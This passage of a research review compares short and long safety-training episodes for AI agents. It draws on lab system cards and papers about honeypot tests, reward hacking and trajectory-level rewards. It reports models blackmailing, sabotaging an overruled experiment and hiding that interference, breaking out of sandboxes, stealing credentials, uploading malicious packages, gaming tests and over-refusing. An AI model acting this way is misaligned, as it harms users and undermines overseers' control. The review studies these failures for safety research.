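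Mythos 5 later uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during one of the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic now considers removing the alignment environments a mistake, and no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness. The decision was understandable, because staff noticed the benefit of fewer questions every day, and the existing tests had never put a model in the situation where the harm appeared. Anthropic says it is now adapting its evaluations to include tasks that are impossible as specified and runs of thousands of turns.

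The documents that accompany Claude releases are less informative about training. In its section on training data and process, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in Claude's constitution. The same phrase appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that Anthropic has since followed with Claude Fable 5.2. Neither section breaks down the safety data or mentions episode length. In its September assessment, Anthropic hypothesizes that updated alignment environments helped to improve its recent models. This implies that the newer models trained on some of these environments, but Anthropic doesn't indicate how many.

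The test results for Mythos 5.1 are a reason to keep the short episodes too, because they suggest that behaviour during long tasks can improve while refusals in chat get worse. The model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

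The table groups the main disclosures so far by training design. Only the first entry is based on a direct statement about the form of the episodes.

| Source | Change in training | Closest design | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026 | Unused tools and more varied system prompts in harmlessness chats | Short chat with tool definitions | Stated: still conversations with a user, with no need for the tools |
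| OpenAI, July 2026 | Practice at remembering instructions on long rollouts | Unclear: a long task, added grading or a late start would all fit | Inferred: a long history before the scored decision |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Alignment reward models across reinforcement learning | Safety grading added to capability episodes | Inferred: as long as the task, if the grader reads all of it |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Existing tasks made impossible, with a reward only for stopping | Long task built for safety | Inferred: set by where the obstacle appears |

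### Do penalties in ordinary tasks carry over?

Adding a safety grader to ordinary tasks can only teach the model about misbehaviour that comes up in those tasks, so the method works only if the model also learns to resist temptations that were not in its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of this. OpenAI had penalised GPT-6 Astra (since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra) for cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they arose in other tasks. It then gave the model a new opportunity to cheat, for which it had built no training environments.

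The test uses ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI picked some of the hardest problems and placed a second flag outside the assigned target, in the infrastructure around the test. One of these second flags was in an internal software registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking into the registry takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident.

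At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases. Astra never attacked them and solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time, so it passed up an easier route to the flag on tasks where honest work almost always failed. By the formula above, a penalty has to be strongest on those tasks to make honesty the better strategy.

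If a model attacks in none of n runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so even 500 runs without an attack would be consistent with a rate of 0.6%. A bigger limitation is that the test covers two planted services and one kind of task, and OpenAI cautions that the result provides limited evidence about others.

Another test in the same system card turned out differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions didn't specify whether Astra was allowed to use the internet. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some of these runs, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers.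 None of the targets was real, because other language models wrote all the tool responses.

Both tests combined a nearly hopeless task with a limit that the model had to infer, but the results were 0% and 12%. One possible explanation is that Astra learned to leave its testers' infrastructure alone more thoroughly than it learned to leave strangers alone. Another is that it sometimes recognized the simulation. Astra often raised that possibility in its reasoning, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. The honeypot result has the same problem, because Astra often considered in its reasoning there whether the task was deliberately impossible.

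When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell thirtyfold, to 2 in 500 runs. Under the original instructions, in a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, the scope of the exercise came up in Astra's reasoning every time, and Astra often went ahead anyway. The more explicit instructions removed most of the room for interpretation. In a long run, the model also has to keep following the instructions hundreds of steps later, which is the ability OpenAI was training in July.

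UK AISI also found that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). If a safety episode ended when the model asked, training would reward the request without testing whether the model waited for an answer. A slightly longer episode could also teach it to wait.

OpenAI's other tests suggest that the lesson carried over unevenly. Two of them use late starts, for testing rather than training. In one, the run begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the obstacle is part of the environment, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished. Astra seems to have learned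 to obey a direct refusal more reliably than to respect an unexplained barrier.

A larger comparison used 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. The researchers kept the earlier conversation in each task fixed and had each model produce a new final turn, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns for serious misbehaviour and 34 of Astra's. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, and in one of the serious cases it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Like other tests that start late in a task, this one covers decisions made deep into real work but not how the model would have handled the earlier turns.

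All of these comparisons are between two different models, so the improvement can't be credited to the penalties alone. OpenAI says it changed how it aligned Astra at every stage, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It used a large set of worked examples to teach Astra to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. It also trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a written policy on when to ask for approval. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases without that policy in its instructions, compared with 18.8% for Sol. With the policy, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra's caution therefore depended much less than Sol's on having the policy in its instructions, but any of the training changes could have produced it. OpenAI may also have used some of the same penalties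 on Sol, in which case the comparison isn't between a model trained with them and one trained without them.

To isolate the effect of the penalties, OpenAI would have to continue training two copies of the same partly trained model, identically except that only one received the penalties, and then run the honeypot test on both. A third copy, with the same penalties applied only in short tasks, would show whether length mattered.

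Anthropic has done something closer to this with its alignment environments. It compared two models trained from the same checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning: the released model and a branch that trained on more of these environments. It scored biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the branch with more alignment environments 2.8. The released model had also been trained with the new penalty for unnecessary questions. If the other branch hadn't, part of the gap could be due to the released model learning to ask less and assume more.

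## Experiments on whether short safety training carries over to agents

Short safety episodes can change how a model behaves as an agent. Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats, which nearly stopped it from blackmailing and sabotaging people in simulated workplaces. OpenAI got broad improvements by devoting 5% of a reinforcement learning run to realistic conversations. So developers don't seem to need long episodes to teach a model what good behaviour is, but they may need them to maintain that behaviour over hundreds of steps, which these experiments barely test. In the experiments that varied length, training on longer examples worked better, but they used long documents and small grid-world agents, not language models doing long tasks.

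### Advice chats against simulated blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour with three honeypot evaluations, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The blackmail test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. The model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge of wiping it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

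Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. To lower that rate, the team generated about 10,000 transcripts of the model facing similar temptations in near-copies of the tests. They removed the transcripts in which it gave in, using a language model to identify them. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on the rest, which all showed the right decision, lowered the rate only to 15%.

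The team then kept the scenarios and changed the replies. While generating the transcripts, they added a system prompt instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, then deleted it before training. The model now explained why it wouldn't give in to the temptation, which it had often simply ignored in the earlier transcripts. Training on the best version of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

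In the most surprising dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, so the model itself faces no temptation. One user, who runs cybersecurity for a power grid, asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on only 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on the set 28 times larger. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment, where training on near-copies of the tests had helped less.

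If a safety episode had to resemble the situation an agent will face, the near-copies should have worked much better than the advice chats, because only they gave the model the right role, a goal of its own and a chance to cheat. The result shows that a model can learn a principle in one setting and apply it in a very different one. In the database example, a chat in which a user asks whether to delete customer records to pass a test could plausibly teach a model why it shouldn't do so itself. The experiment doesn't directly test whether episodes need to be long, because length is only one kind of resemblance and the near-copies weren't long either.

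The content of the replies mattered a great deal. In the last step of building the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time without this step and about 1% of the time with it, although the questions and format were the same in both versions. A developer who lengthened its episodes and improved its answers at the same time could easily attribute a difference like this to length.

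The experiment with unused tools gives weaker support. Kutasov and colleagues first say that it substantially reduced misbehaviour, but their detailed account describes a "small but significant" improvement in how quickly the honeypot scores got better during training. The system prompts also changed, and some described a situation in which the harmful request was supposedly acceptable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the prompts.

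Adding more of the old chat data probably wouldn't have worked. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model, concentrating on the alignment data, misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell only slightly and levelled off early. Short training carried over to agents much better when it taught the reasons for good behaviour than when it consisted of standard chats.

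### What the honeypots leave open

The blackmail scenario requires little more than reading some emails and deciding what to do about them, so a model can fail it by having the wrong priorities but has little opportunity to fail by forgetting. Training on advice chats might help the database agent resist temptation at step 280 without helping it remember what its instructions forbade.

A good score on these tests is also weak evidence of good behavior in other scenarios. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a search for new situations in which leading models misbehave. In one, a research agent has objected to an experiment and been overruled, and the experiment is waiting in the queue. Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the newer safety data, blocked or altered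 the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the team what they had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of its 20 runs.

A result of 8 in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trying versions of it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those two models were especially likely to fail it. The experiment also provides no evidence that length is the cause. An agent might overrule its managers here because it cares about the objection, and more advice chats could address that.

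It is also still unclear whether the benefits of short training last through the long capability training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small model. One had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, followed by different mixes of chats. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned.

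This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, which Anthropic chose because they were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. A harder test would be to train the same four versions at length on coding tasks that reward only the result. Some of those tasks would inevitably have flaws that let a model cheat, and Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such flaws.

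### When capability training teaches cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, shows why this limit matters. The team gave a model factual knowledge about reward hacks and then trained it in environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

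Good safety chats may therefore not be enough when capability episodes reward cheating. Longer safety episodes are one possible answer. Another is inoculation prompting, which adds a few words to the prompt but no steps to the episode. Developers tell the model during training that the undesirable behaviour is acceptable there, which makes the model less likely to carry the behaviour into situations without that instruction. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that a version of this reduced the emergent misalignment.

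In a later Anthropic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were open to hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made such attacks. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, a model from this line of work attacked the company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did.

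Yet the same model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Honeypots can therefore be misleading as tests of short safety training, because a model that misbehaves only when it can raise a visible score might ignore a chance to blackmail someone and still cheat on a 300-step coding task. The experiment shows that tests of short safety training should include tasks with a visible score. Qi and colleagues didn't compare short safety episodes with long ones, so we can't tell which would have prevented the misbehavior.

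### Rewarding good character in 5% of training

OpenAI's experiment partly answers the question, because it tested whether rewarding good behaviour in conversations also reduces cheating elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations cover twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each has its own criteria for a good response. In one, a warehouse manager with 50 minutes until an important visit wants to update the firmware on 620 robots to make their lights brighter. A good response finds the least risky way to do it and explains the remaining risk.

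These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, all of it on standard data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The first model became less deceptive when using tools, although the researchers had not specifically trained it to behave well with them.

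A narrower version of the experiment used only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating. So health conversations reduced reward hacking in code, which Kutasov and colleagues had excluded from their claims. But 0.400 is still a poor score. The rest of the training was also OpenAI's standard mixture, whereas Qi and colleagues filled theirs with hackable tasks, so the benefit might be smaller when the incentive to cheat is strong.

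The researchers also tested whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement. They trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. This fits Anthropic's result from rewriting the advice. In both cases, the format stayed the same and the outcome depended on what the training counted as a good answer.

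Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and the increase was 16.1 points on the test of deceptive tool use. Refusals don't explain all of the gain, because the trained model still scored better on that test among samples where neither model refused. But refusals could matter more in long tasks, where an agent that stops at step 280 may leave a database half-repaired rather than just leave one question unanswered.

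OpenAI's experiment also offers some evidence on whether good behaviour persists through other training. The safety conversations ran alongside standard reinforcement learning, so the model developed the good behaviour while learning other things. It scored 7.1 points higher than the comparison model on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, so the safety data didn't obviously interfere with its other learning. The result supports mixing short safety episodes into ordinary training, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say how long the standard tasks were, so it doesn't show how well this works as those tasks get longer.

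### Refusals that fail at the first tool call

Some safety lessons fail to carry over before episode length can have any effect. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. One pair might ask for an improper change to a student's grade, first in an ordinary chat and then with a tool that can change grades. Simple programs checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

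The main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat. If R is the set of those requests, the failure rate is

Δ = (requests in R that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests in R)

A model can't improve this figure just by refusing more often in chat. It ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

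Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Raising the activity back to its level in chat eliminated some of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the model stopped using the tool rather than using it safely. A fix that makes a model more inclined to refuse might therefore reduce harm without teaching it to use tools safely.

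*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a related problem in stronger models. All six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes refused in words after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised. However, the benchmark is strict, because in most of its domains any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden. The researchers judged refusal by the model's final message, so a model that looked up a record, realised it was private and declined to share it would count as a failure. If the lookup was off limits, that is still a failure, but it is less alarming than a model saying it won't do something while doing it.

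Neither study trained a model, and the developers' original safety data may well have included tools. The matched requests in *Behavior Beyond Text* also differ in wording, because the versions with tools mention them. Still, the models failed in very short interactions, so the failures didn't depend on a long history. Practice with tools is therefore a more natural remedy than longer episodes. A developer could provide it in episodes of two or three steps, as long as the model has to decide whether to use the tool, which Anthropic's chats with unused tools never required.

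### More alignment environments, less biased reasoning

Anthropic's alignment training environments do require such decisions, and the two branches of Mythos 5 give some idea of their effect. Biased reasoning was a major concern in the incident where the model uploaded a malicious package. To measure it, Anthropic built twelve simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a rule or a warning sign. For example, a model told not to attack outside systems might argue that publishing a package to a registry doesn't count as an attack.

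After the split, the branch with more alignment environments improved by 2.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the released version improved by 1.1. If both branches trained for similar lengths of time, nearly half of the 2.4 points would have been gained without the extra environments. The remaining 1.3 points are a better estimate of their effect, though the changed rewards may account for part of it.

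Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the behaviour. Its classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model argued that a violation was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. The rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't consistently rewarding such reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause, though the alignment environments appear to have reduced the behaviour.

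The comparison between the branches supports agentic safety training more directly than the advice chats do, but it can't show whether episode length caused the improvement. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a broader and more diverse set of environments. These involve working with tools, meeting an obstacle and giving up a reward that the model would normally pursue, and any of those could explain the result.

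### Experiments that changed the length

The closest thing to a direct test of length in language models uses long documents. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled 17,000 safety examples averaging about 41,000 tokens, with most of the tokens in text placed before a question. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long text. They fine-tuned two small open models on one version or the other, mixed with ordinary long-context data. The long version improved safety on long inputs more than the short version did.

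Here the model only partly combined the safety it learned from short examples with the ability to handle long inputs it learned from capability data, which challenges the assumption behind many training recipes that a model can combine the two by itself. The comparison is imperfect because removing a document can also remove what the model was supposed to notice, but in five of the eight training tasks the danger is in the question and the document is harmless. Training on the long version also improved safety on inputs longer than any in training, so safety episodes may need to be long, but not as long as the longest real runs.

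Every example pairs one long prompt, which may contain earlier dialogues, with one safe response, so this experiment tests depth, not the number of steps. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that can read images on conversations averaging six to seven turns, in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies. Their 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 25 to 65 on multi-turn tests and from 56 to 88 on single-turn ones. Training on longer conversations evidently didn't damage safety in short ones. But the attacks, the data and the grader also changed with the number of turns, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

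*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents that differ only in the length of the records they trained on, which was 300 steps for one and 1,500 for the other. Both agents move around a small grid and adapt by reading a record of their earlier attempts, without changing their weights. Each made 50 attempts at a task. By the tenth attempt, the agent trained on shorter records was safer, scoring 1.1 on a measure of unsafe behaviour compared with 2.4 for the other. By the fiftieth, its score had risen to 4.7, while the other agent's had fallen to 0.6.

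A developer that tested both agents only at the shorter length would have chosen the one that later became much less safe. Language models have seen far more varied data than these agents, and may cope better with histories longer than those in their safety training. But the result is a good reason not to rely on short tests when deciding whether short training is enough.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they vary length alone? |
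|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice chats | Reasoning in the replies, and whether the model or the user faces the dilemma | No |
| Kutasov and colleagues, unused tools | Tool definitions and system prompts | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Training on hackable capability tasks | No |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Beneficial-trait conversations, and separately the reward for them | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tools and wording at test time, with no new training | No |
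| Anthropic, biased reasoning | Number and diversity of alignment environments | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Long text before the same questions and answers | Nearly, but removing the text can remove evidence |
| Hu and colleagues | Number of turns, attacks, data and grader | No |
| *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | Length of the training history | Yes, in small grid-world agents |

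None of these studies varies length alone for a language model working as an agent. A developer could do so by writing one set of dilemmas like the one in the database example and placing each at steps 3, 30 and 280 of similar coding sessions. Three copies of a model would each train on one placement, with the same rewards and the same number of scored decisions, and then face new dilemmas at all three depths. The copies would also need equal amounts of ordinary long-context training, so that the one trained at step 3 wasn't simply worse at reading long histories. If that copy behaved as well at step 280 as the others, there would be little reason to make safety episodes longer to prevent this kind of failure. Starting each episode late, from a recorded history, would keep the amount of compute fairly low.

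## Academic methods that train safety on whole trajectories

Researchers outside the leading AI labs have developed several methods that grade an agent's safety over a whole run instead of a single reply. They often call this "trajectory-level" training. The term describes how much of the run the grader reads, and the runs are short. In the papers that report the length of the runs used for training, it is between 4 and 20 turns or steps, compared with an average of about 64 turns in the coding set-up cited in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

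Episodes this short still let a model practise safe decisions while using tools. The papers also include their reward formulas, so outsiders can work out what behaviour the training encourages.

### MOSAIC: comparing pairs of runs

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a Microsoft Research method that makes the safety decision a separate step. At each turn, the agent writes a plan. It can then write a safety check, which considers, for example, whether the action is irreversible or a tool result has revealed a new risk. Finally, it calls a tool, gives its answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run. The agent learns when a check is worth the extra tokens.

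During training, the agent attempts each task four times. GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and its total over three comparisons is r_align. The full reward for a run τ is

R(τ) = r_align + r_fmt − p_len

where r_fmt gives up to 2 points for correct formatting and p_len penalises long turns. For a turn of L tokens, p_len is zero up to 400 tokens and (L − 400)/400 after that.

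Comparing pairs helps when two runs end the same way. One agent might refuse immediately, while another follows a hidden instruction for several steps before refusing. A grader that scores each run separately can easily give both the same score. Comparison also eases GRPO's problem with identical scores, because the judge can still rank four well-behaved attempts. But because the ranking is relative and the four attempts always share six points, training reinforces the least bad attempt even when all four are unsafe.

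In one training example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound wave therapy. The attempt that found and read a research file scored 2.5. A refusal scored 2, and two answers from memory scored 1 and 0.5. The judge was instructed to mark down refusals of harmless requests, yet it scored this refusal above two harmless answers. The refusal also scored above the group average of 1.5, so this part of the reward would make such refusals more likely.

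The table compares three models before and after training. The refusal rates come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. The other two columns come from Agent Security Bench, where the attacks are malicious instructions in the user's prompt.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
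| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% | 19% → 28% |

All three models ended up refusing almost the same share of harmful tasks, although they started 20 points apart. This suggests that the judge's preferences set the level of caution. Phi-4 had been refusing far too much, and training made it more useful but easier to attack. Applying the method to a cautious model could therefore make it less safe.

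The evidence for the explicit safety check is mixed. Without it, Qwen2.5 refused only 59% of harmful tasks. But it also refused fewer harmless ones (7%), and attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 24% of the time instead of 33%. After training, Qwen3 wrote a safety check on just 0.1% of its AgentHarm turns, so the check can hardly explain its improvement. The evidence for pairwise comparison is somewhat stronger. When the judge scored each run separately, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and attacks in the prompt succeeded 51% of the time instead of 42%.

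MOSAIC allows at most 20 turns, and its length penalty makes each turn shorter. On harmless AgentHarm tasks, Qwen3's output fell from 1,172 to 262 tokens per turn. At that rate, a run that used all 20 turns would contain about 5,200 generated tokens, compared with 150,000 in the database example.

### RUBAS: a checklist for each task

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the overall judgment with a checklist. GPT-5.1 generates a task and a simulated environment, then writes criteria for that task. For example, the agent might have to call one tool, avoid another, and keep passwords out of its tool calls. The model being trained attempts each task eight times, and simple programs check almost all the criteria. A separate safety model decides only whether the final reply is a refusal.

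The criteria cover four dimensions: tool-use safety, argument safety (what the agent passes to its tools), response safety and helpfulness. If p_i is the weighted share of criteria that a run meets in dimension i, then

r_i = 2p_i − 1

R_rubric = (Σ w_i r_i) / (Σ w_i)

where w_i is the weight of the dimension. The final reward subtracts 0.6 if the agent's last response contains no reasoning, because a model might otherwise skip reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. A run that doesn't finish gets −0.5 whatever it did.

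The weights depend on the kind of task. For harmful requests, helpfulness has zero weight. For "sensitive" requests, which are legitimate but risky, the weights are 2.5 for tool use, 2 for arguments, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. Suppose the database repair were a sensitive task and its checklist defined helpfulness as making the test pass. An agent that deleted the records would fail on tool use and succeed on everything else, for a reward of 3.5/8.5, or 0.41. An agent that left the records alone would fail only on helpfulness and also get 0.41. A better checklist would count stopping to ask as helpful, so the reward depends heavily on how well GPT-5.1 writes the criteria.

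Loye and colleagues report an average risk score over four safety benchmarks, where lower is better. Training reduced it from 52.7% to 15.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 54.8% to 24.8% for Qwen3-14B. Scores on ordinary function calls fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.5% for the 8B model and from 85.3% to 82.5% for the 14B model. For GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, the risk score fell from 37.1% to 28.2% and the function-calling score rose from 68.4% to 71.0%.

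A much simpler reward, adapted from Sha and colleagues' (2025) method for teaching an agent when to act, refuse or ask, did nearly as well as the checklist on Qwen3-14B. (*Beyond Task Completion* discusses that method as earlier work and uses a different one, described below.) With the simpler reward, risk was 24.2% for Qwen3-8B, 8.3 points higher than with the checklist, and 26.4% for Qwen3-14B, 1.6 points higher. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the simpler reward ruined the model's ability to call tools.

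The function-calling test could easily miss over-refusal, because a model can handle routine calls well and still reject harmless requests that sound dangerous. Only 118 of the 2,353 training tasks were benign, while 2,000 were harmful. Caution is also hard to tell from confusion in one of the paper's examples. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps, and models trained in other ways delete a banking app. The RUBAS model asks which apps to remove, and Loye and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the risk. But the reason given in its printed reasoning is a mistaken assumption that it has no way to look up the apps' sizes.

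RUBAS has the shortest episodes, at no more than four turns of 1,024 tokens each. Its task-generation instructions specify one to three actions and "brief" work. For most harmful requests, the correct behaviour is to refuse without calling any tool, so the ideal episode is a single reply. The reward's score for the final reply also mattered most. Removing response safety from the checklist worsened Qwen3-8B's risk score by 12.0 points, compared with 5.7 for removing tool-use safety.

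### Cheaper environments and desktop tasks

The computing resources that environments require are one reason to keep episodes few and short. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reduces them by replacing full computer systems with small Python programs that simulate only what a task needs. The laboratory loaded 10,000 of these environments at once in under 2.5 gigabytes of memory. The paper's grader, also called AgentDoG 1.5, is small and reads whole trajectories. It first selects safe examples for supervised fine-tuning, then provides a safety score during reinforcement learning, while fixed rules provide a task score.

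For harmless tasks the reward is U, and for malicious requests it is S. When a harmless task contains a hidden attack, it is

R = 0.5U + 0.25S + 0.25US

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent gets more reward for finishing the task while also obeying the attacker (0.5) than for resisting the attack but failing the task (0.25). To get the full reward, it must finish the task and resist the attack.

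Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together cut Qwen3.5-4B's harm score on AgentHarm from 57.5% to 18.0%, but the model also completed fewer harmless tasks. Its success rate on these fell from 77.2% to 53.0% on AgentDojo, a test of agents facing hidden instructions, and from 49.4% to 22.8% on AgentDyn, which involves longer interactions. Fine-tuning on harmless tool-use examples alone had already lowered the two rates to 36.1% and 25.0%, so the safety data was not the only cause. Adding the filtered safety data raised the AgentDojo rate to 42.5% but cut the AgentDyn rate to 6.1%, and reinforcement learning then recovered part of the loss.

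The fine-tuning examples in *AgentDoG 1.5* are at most 16,384 tokens long. A benchmark built with the same data generator averages about 9 turns and 3,950 tokens. The paper also mentions training for 400 "rollout steps", which are rounds of training rather than actions in an episode. It notes that long tasks often involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls.

*SafeEvolve* improves the agent's instructions along with the model. It runs the agent, collects its safety failures, and proposes a change to one part of the safety prompt or one of the agent's reusable written procedures. It keeps the change only if the average reward on the same tasks rises without harming safety, usefulness or execution. The model then learns to use the improved instructions through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in runs that end when the agent stops or reaches a fixed turn limit.

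For Qwen3.5-4B, this cut the AgentHarm harm score from 56.5 to 12.3 and the rate of successful AgentDojo attacks from 2.4% to 0.8%, while success on harmless AgentDojo tasks rose from 59.8% to 61.9%. These results aren't directly comparable with those in *AgentDoG 1.5*, though the trade-off looks much better here. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, the same base model completed 77.2% of harmless AgentDojo tasks before any training, and 10.5% of attacks on it succeeded.

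Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, are trained on somewhat longer safety examples. *Beyond Task Completion* presents SCOPE, a method that adds a hazard, such as a phishing page, to an ordinary desktop task without changing the goal. A program checks after every step whether the agent has triggered the hazard, so the agent can't hide the evidence afterward. SCOPE teaches safety through supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs, including safe completions and refusals. It uses reinforcement learning only for capability tasks.

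This makes SCOPE a useful test of whether safety training survives later capability training. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's success on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks with up to 50 steps, from 49.7% to 54.2%. The share of attacks the model avoided on another benchmark fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Most of the safety survived, although a longer run or tasks that reward cheating might weaken it more.

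SCOPE's dataset also appears in *Safactory* (2025), which describes a platform for running and training agents. The dataset contains 10,496 recorded runs, averaging 15.07 steps across capability and safety tasks. But *Safactory* reports reinforcement learning only on geometry problems, with at most 10 steps. Its safety result came from adding lessons from past runs to Kimi K2.5's prompt, which raised the share of desktop runs without a safety failure from 32.2% to 71.1%. The evaluation had not yet measured whether the model still finished its tasks, so it may have had fewer safety failures because it did less.

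### Short by the standard of deployed agents

The table gives the available figures for the length of safety training data.

| Method | Models trained | How it teaches safety | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
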